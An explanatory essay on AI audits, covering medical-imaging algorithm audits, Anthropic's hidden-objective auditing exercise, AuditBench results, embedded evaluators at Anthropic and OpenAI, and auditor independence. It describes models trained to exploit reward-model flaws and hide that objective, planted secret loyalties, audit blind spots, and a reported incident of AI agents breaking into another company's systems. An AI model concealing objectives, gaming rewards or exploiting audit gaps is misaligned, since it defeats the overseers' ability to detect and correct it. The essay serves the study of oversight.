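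## What professional auditors can establish, and for whom

A patient who cannot check a normal mammogram herself may still have good reason to rely on it if someone competent has examined the software that cleared it, which is what the weak audit demand requires. How much the examination helps her depends on what the examiners can learn beyond the software's past results and whether they are free to report it.

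### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a method that both hospitals and developers can use. They want auditors to look for the worst mistake a system could make, whereas a track record mainly shows how well it usually does. The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the system is for, who will use it and how it should help patients. This would expose a hospital that planned to use a system for a question nobody had tested it on.
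2. **Mapping.** They follow a patient's path through the clinic, list what could go wrong at each step and rank the dangers by how severe and how likely they are.
3. **Collecting materials.** They gather earlier test results, a description of the training data, and either the system itself or a way of running new cases through it.
4. **Testing.** They read through the known errors for common features, compare results for different groups of patients, and try inputs chosen to cause trouble.
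5. **Reflection.** They decide what to do about the faults. The developer might retrain the system or move its threshold, while the clinic might add a human check, exclude some patients or stop using it. They also plan the next audit.

In one example from the testing stage, software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an area under the curve (the chance that it rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one) of 0.87. The figure was 0.94 for X-rays showing a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, but only 0.77 for X-rays without one. The software had partly learned to detect the treatment, so it did worse with untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. Its results already contained the evidence of this, but nobody could see it until someone thought to label which X-rays showed a drain.

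Auditors can do much of this without seeing the system's inner workings. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of access to a system's code by running new cases through the system. They also treat access to the full training data as a low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on the images it learned from and still do badly in a clinic. A good description of the data may be enough to show, for example, that it included few patients of a certain kind.

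### The hip fracture audit

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited software that looks for broken hips in this way. They tested it on 400 X-rays, half of them showing a fracture. Its area under the curve was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips, and no doctor in the study matched it on either measure. These results alone would have given a hospital good reason to use it.

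A radiologist then went through all ten of its errors, which were nine missed fractures and one false alarm. Several involved bones that looked unusual, either because of Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or because the top of the thigh bone was badly misshapen. The researchers went back through the X-rays and found six cases of this kind:

| X-rays | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
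| Abnormal bones or joints | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All others | 394 | 7 | 1.8% |
| Total | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

With only six cases, the true error rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The researchers also defined the group after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. They accept that the figure may not be statistically reliable, and say they were looking for possible dangers, not measuring them. A sensible hospital would test the software on more patients with abnormal bones, and have a radiologist read such patients' X-rays in the meantime.

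Another missed fracture was more surprising, because the broken pieces had moved far out of line and Liu and colleagues describe it as extremely obvious. Even the separate results for each type of fracture did not reveal this problem, since the area under the curve was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. That measure only compares the ratings of broken and healthy hips, so it can be perfect even if a fracture's rating falls below the threshold at which the software reports one.

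Heat maps suggested that the software relied mainly on the inner curve of the hip and hardly at all on the outer edge of the bone, even where the break was clearly visible there. It may have missed the fracture in this case because the displaced pieces happened to form a smooth inner curve. The researchers warn that little can be learned from a single error, and that heat maps have known failings.

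They also tried the software on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. The area under the curve was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, Australia, the software found only 30 of 40 fractures, or 75%. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 restored the detection rate but caused more false alarms. More good results from Adelaide would not have revealed this problem.

The auditors had developed the software themselves and still published its faults. A company with a product to sell might be less willing to do so.

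### Searching for a hidden objective

Unlike a scan reader, a language model that can detect a test might behave well whenever auditors try new cases on it. Some auditors therefore also study how the model was trained and what happens inside it. To check whether these methods work, they need a model with a hidden trait that somebody already knows about. Anthropic made one for an exercise in 2025.

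Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it then exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. The model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and the researchers trained it not to reveal this.

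Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's activity into features that people can often name. Another method was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it was more likely to reveal the objective.

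The exercise suggests that access matters, but it is weak evidence for the value of looking inside a network. Only one team lacked the extra access. The training data also contained documents that described the flaws outright, so a team could find most of the answer by searching it. If a model acquired an objective by accident, its training data would probably contain no such description.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing methods on a larger scale. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, in four models. An AI agent questioned each of the 56 models and made ten guesses about what was planted, succeeding if any guess was right.

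| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a second AI that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful method did not involve looking inside the models. Tools for looking inside them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. These tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

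The internal tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent did not use, could not distinguish from noise or failed to interpret. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might have done more with the same evidence. The agent also had no access to the training data, and that access may have mattered most in the 2025 exercise.

### What a clean search is worth

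Let *h* be the chance, before an audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and *d* the chance that the audit would find one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden objective after a search that finds nothing is

*h*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)]

Suppose that *h*, the chance before the audit that a system has a hidden objective, is 10%. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, like the best method in AuditBench, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If it detects 35.5%, the chance falls only to 6.7%. Even an audit that detects 90% would leave a chance of about 1.1%. A clean result should therefore make people somewhat more confident, but it cannot prove that the system has no hidden objective.

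Nobody knows *d* for a real model. AuditBench may overstate it, because an auditor who makes ten guesses about a real model has nobody to confirm which is right. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models stated their planted bias and how often an auditing agent found it by questioning them. An auditor's score on such models therefore depends partly on how often they state the bias, and a model that never stated its aim would probably be harder to catch.

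### Who examines leading AI systems now

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Outside evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

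Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's permission to publish.

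In November, METR showed that an outside check can correct a company's account of itself. It had interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. Anthropic describes this work as separate from its plan to embed evaluators. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much AI development at the company was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

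METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less independent, because Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although it lists financial independence among the conditions for a good evaluator, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

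OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies models' internal activity during training and will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

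OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the arrangements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

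Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The companies have agreed to hire an external auditor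 by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The outside auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is a narrower question than whether the models are safe, because a control can operate as intended and still miss a danger it was not set up to detect.

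### Comparison with medical licensing boards

These arrangements give evaluators less power than the American state boards that license doctors:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | State medical board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff | Can usually demand records and testimony by law |
| Who chooses the examiner | The company | The company | The state |
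| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say | Publishes disciplinary decisions, though most complaints stay confidential |
| Power to stop the work | None | None | Can suspend or revoke a licence |

METR's team probably sees more of Anthropic's daily work than a medical board sees of a doctor's. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, while a doctor under investigation usually cannot refuse to hand over records. The European Union's AI Office is closer to a medical board in this respect, because it can order companies to give it access.

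An evaluator's independence depends on whether those it evaluates can replace it, as well as on who pays it. Doctors' licence fees provide much of medical boards' funding, but a doctor who dislikes a board's decision cannot hire a more lenient board in the same state. An AI company can choose another evaluator when an agreement ends, so even an unpaid evaluator that wants to keep its access may have some reason to avoid offending the company.

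### Who audits the auditors

A rule that nobody should rely on anything until a reliable auditor has examined it would also rule out relying on audits. People rely on auditors too, so a second auditor would have to examine the first, a third would have to examine the second, and so on. This chain would have to go on forever, return to an earlier auditor, or stop at someone nobody has audited.

Researchers built AuditBench to test auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, and others then examined whether such models make for a fair test. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they gave much of the analysis to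 AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Checks can support each other even if none of them is beyond doubt, and this answers the regress. A cook who suspects her kitchen scales are wrong can weigh a one-kilogram bag of sugar on them. The bag might be wrong too, but then a second bag or a neighbour's scales would probably give a different result. She doesn't need a perfect measure, because an error in any one measure is likely to show up as a disagreement with the others.

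Multiple audits, like second opinions on a scan, help only if they are independent. Auditors who all use the same tool miss the same kinds of problems, so using two different methods can be more useful than running the better one twice. In AuditBench, an agent that relied on conversation detected that a model deferred too much to users in only 17 of 64 runs. When the agent could also read the results of a separate automated test, it detected this in 41 runs. But its successes at finding a planted concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

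Auditors also need to be open to correction. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix explaining the differences. If audited scan readers later miss many cancers, hospitals will also learn that the audits were poor.

Correcting mistakes afterwards is less reassuring when the first failure could be a catastrophe. In such cases, auditors can build a track record by searching for faults that other people have planted. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. But this only tests auditors on the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to plant.

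### When a layperson can rely on an audit

Few patients will read an audit of an AI system that interprets medical scans, and most would not understand it. As with a radiologist's reading, they can reasonably rely on the audit if they have good reason to think the auditors had good reasons for their conclusion. Passing an audit is evidence that a system is safe only if an unsafe system would probably have failed.

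Suppose an auditor passes nearly every safe system and 20% of unsafe ones. A safe system is then about five times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the company can secretly hire five such auditors, who work independently, and publish only the most favourable report, an unsafe system has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass. A safe system is then only about 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to have a published pass. The right to publish lets auditors reveal failures the company would hide, so it protects even people who never read the reports.

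A layperson, or a journalist or patients' group on her behalf, can find out some of what matters without technical knowledge:

- who chose and paid the auditor
- whether the auditor could have published a bad result
- whether the audit covered this version of the system and this use of it
- whether the auditor has ever reported something that a client would have preferred to hide

METR does well on the last of these because of what it said about Anthropic's risk report. Redactions are harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, helps by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

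The same audit can be more useful to some people than to others. The hip fracture audit gave doctors in Adelaide a good idea of which patients to watch. Stanford mainly learned from it that the hospital had to set its own threshold. A patient at a third hospital would need to know that somebody there had set one for that hospital too.

A poor audit can leave people worse off than no audit. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years, although the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of the implants were rupturing. By then hundreds of thousands of women had them. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that European law had not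 generally required certification firms to inspect the implants or visit unannounced. The women had reason to think somebody competent had checked the implants, but TÜV Rheinland had mainly checked PIP's documents and procedures.

A careless audit of a scan reader could do similar harm if clinics stopped comparing the software's results with later diagnoses because it had a certificate. Patients who learned that the auditors had failed them might then distrust careful auditors too, because patients can't easily tell careful auditors from careless ones.
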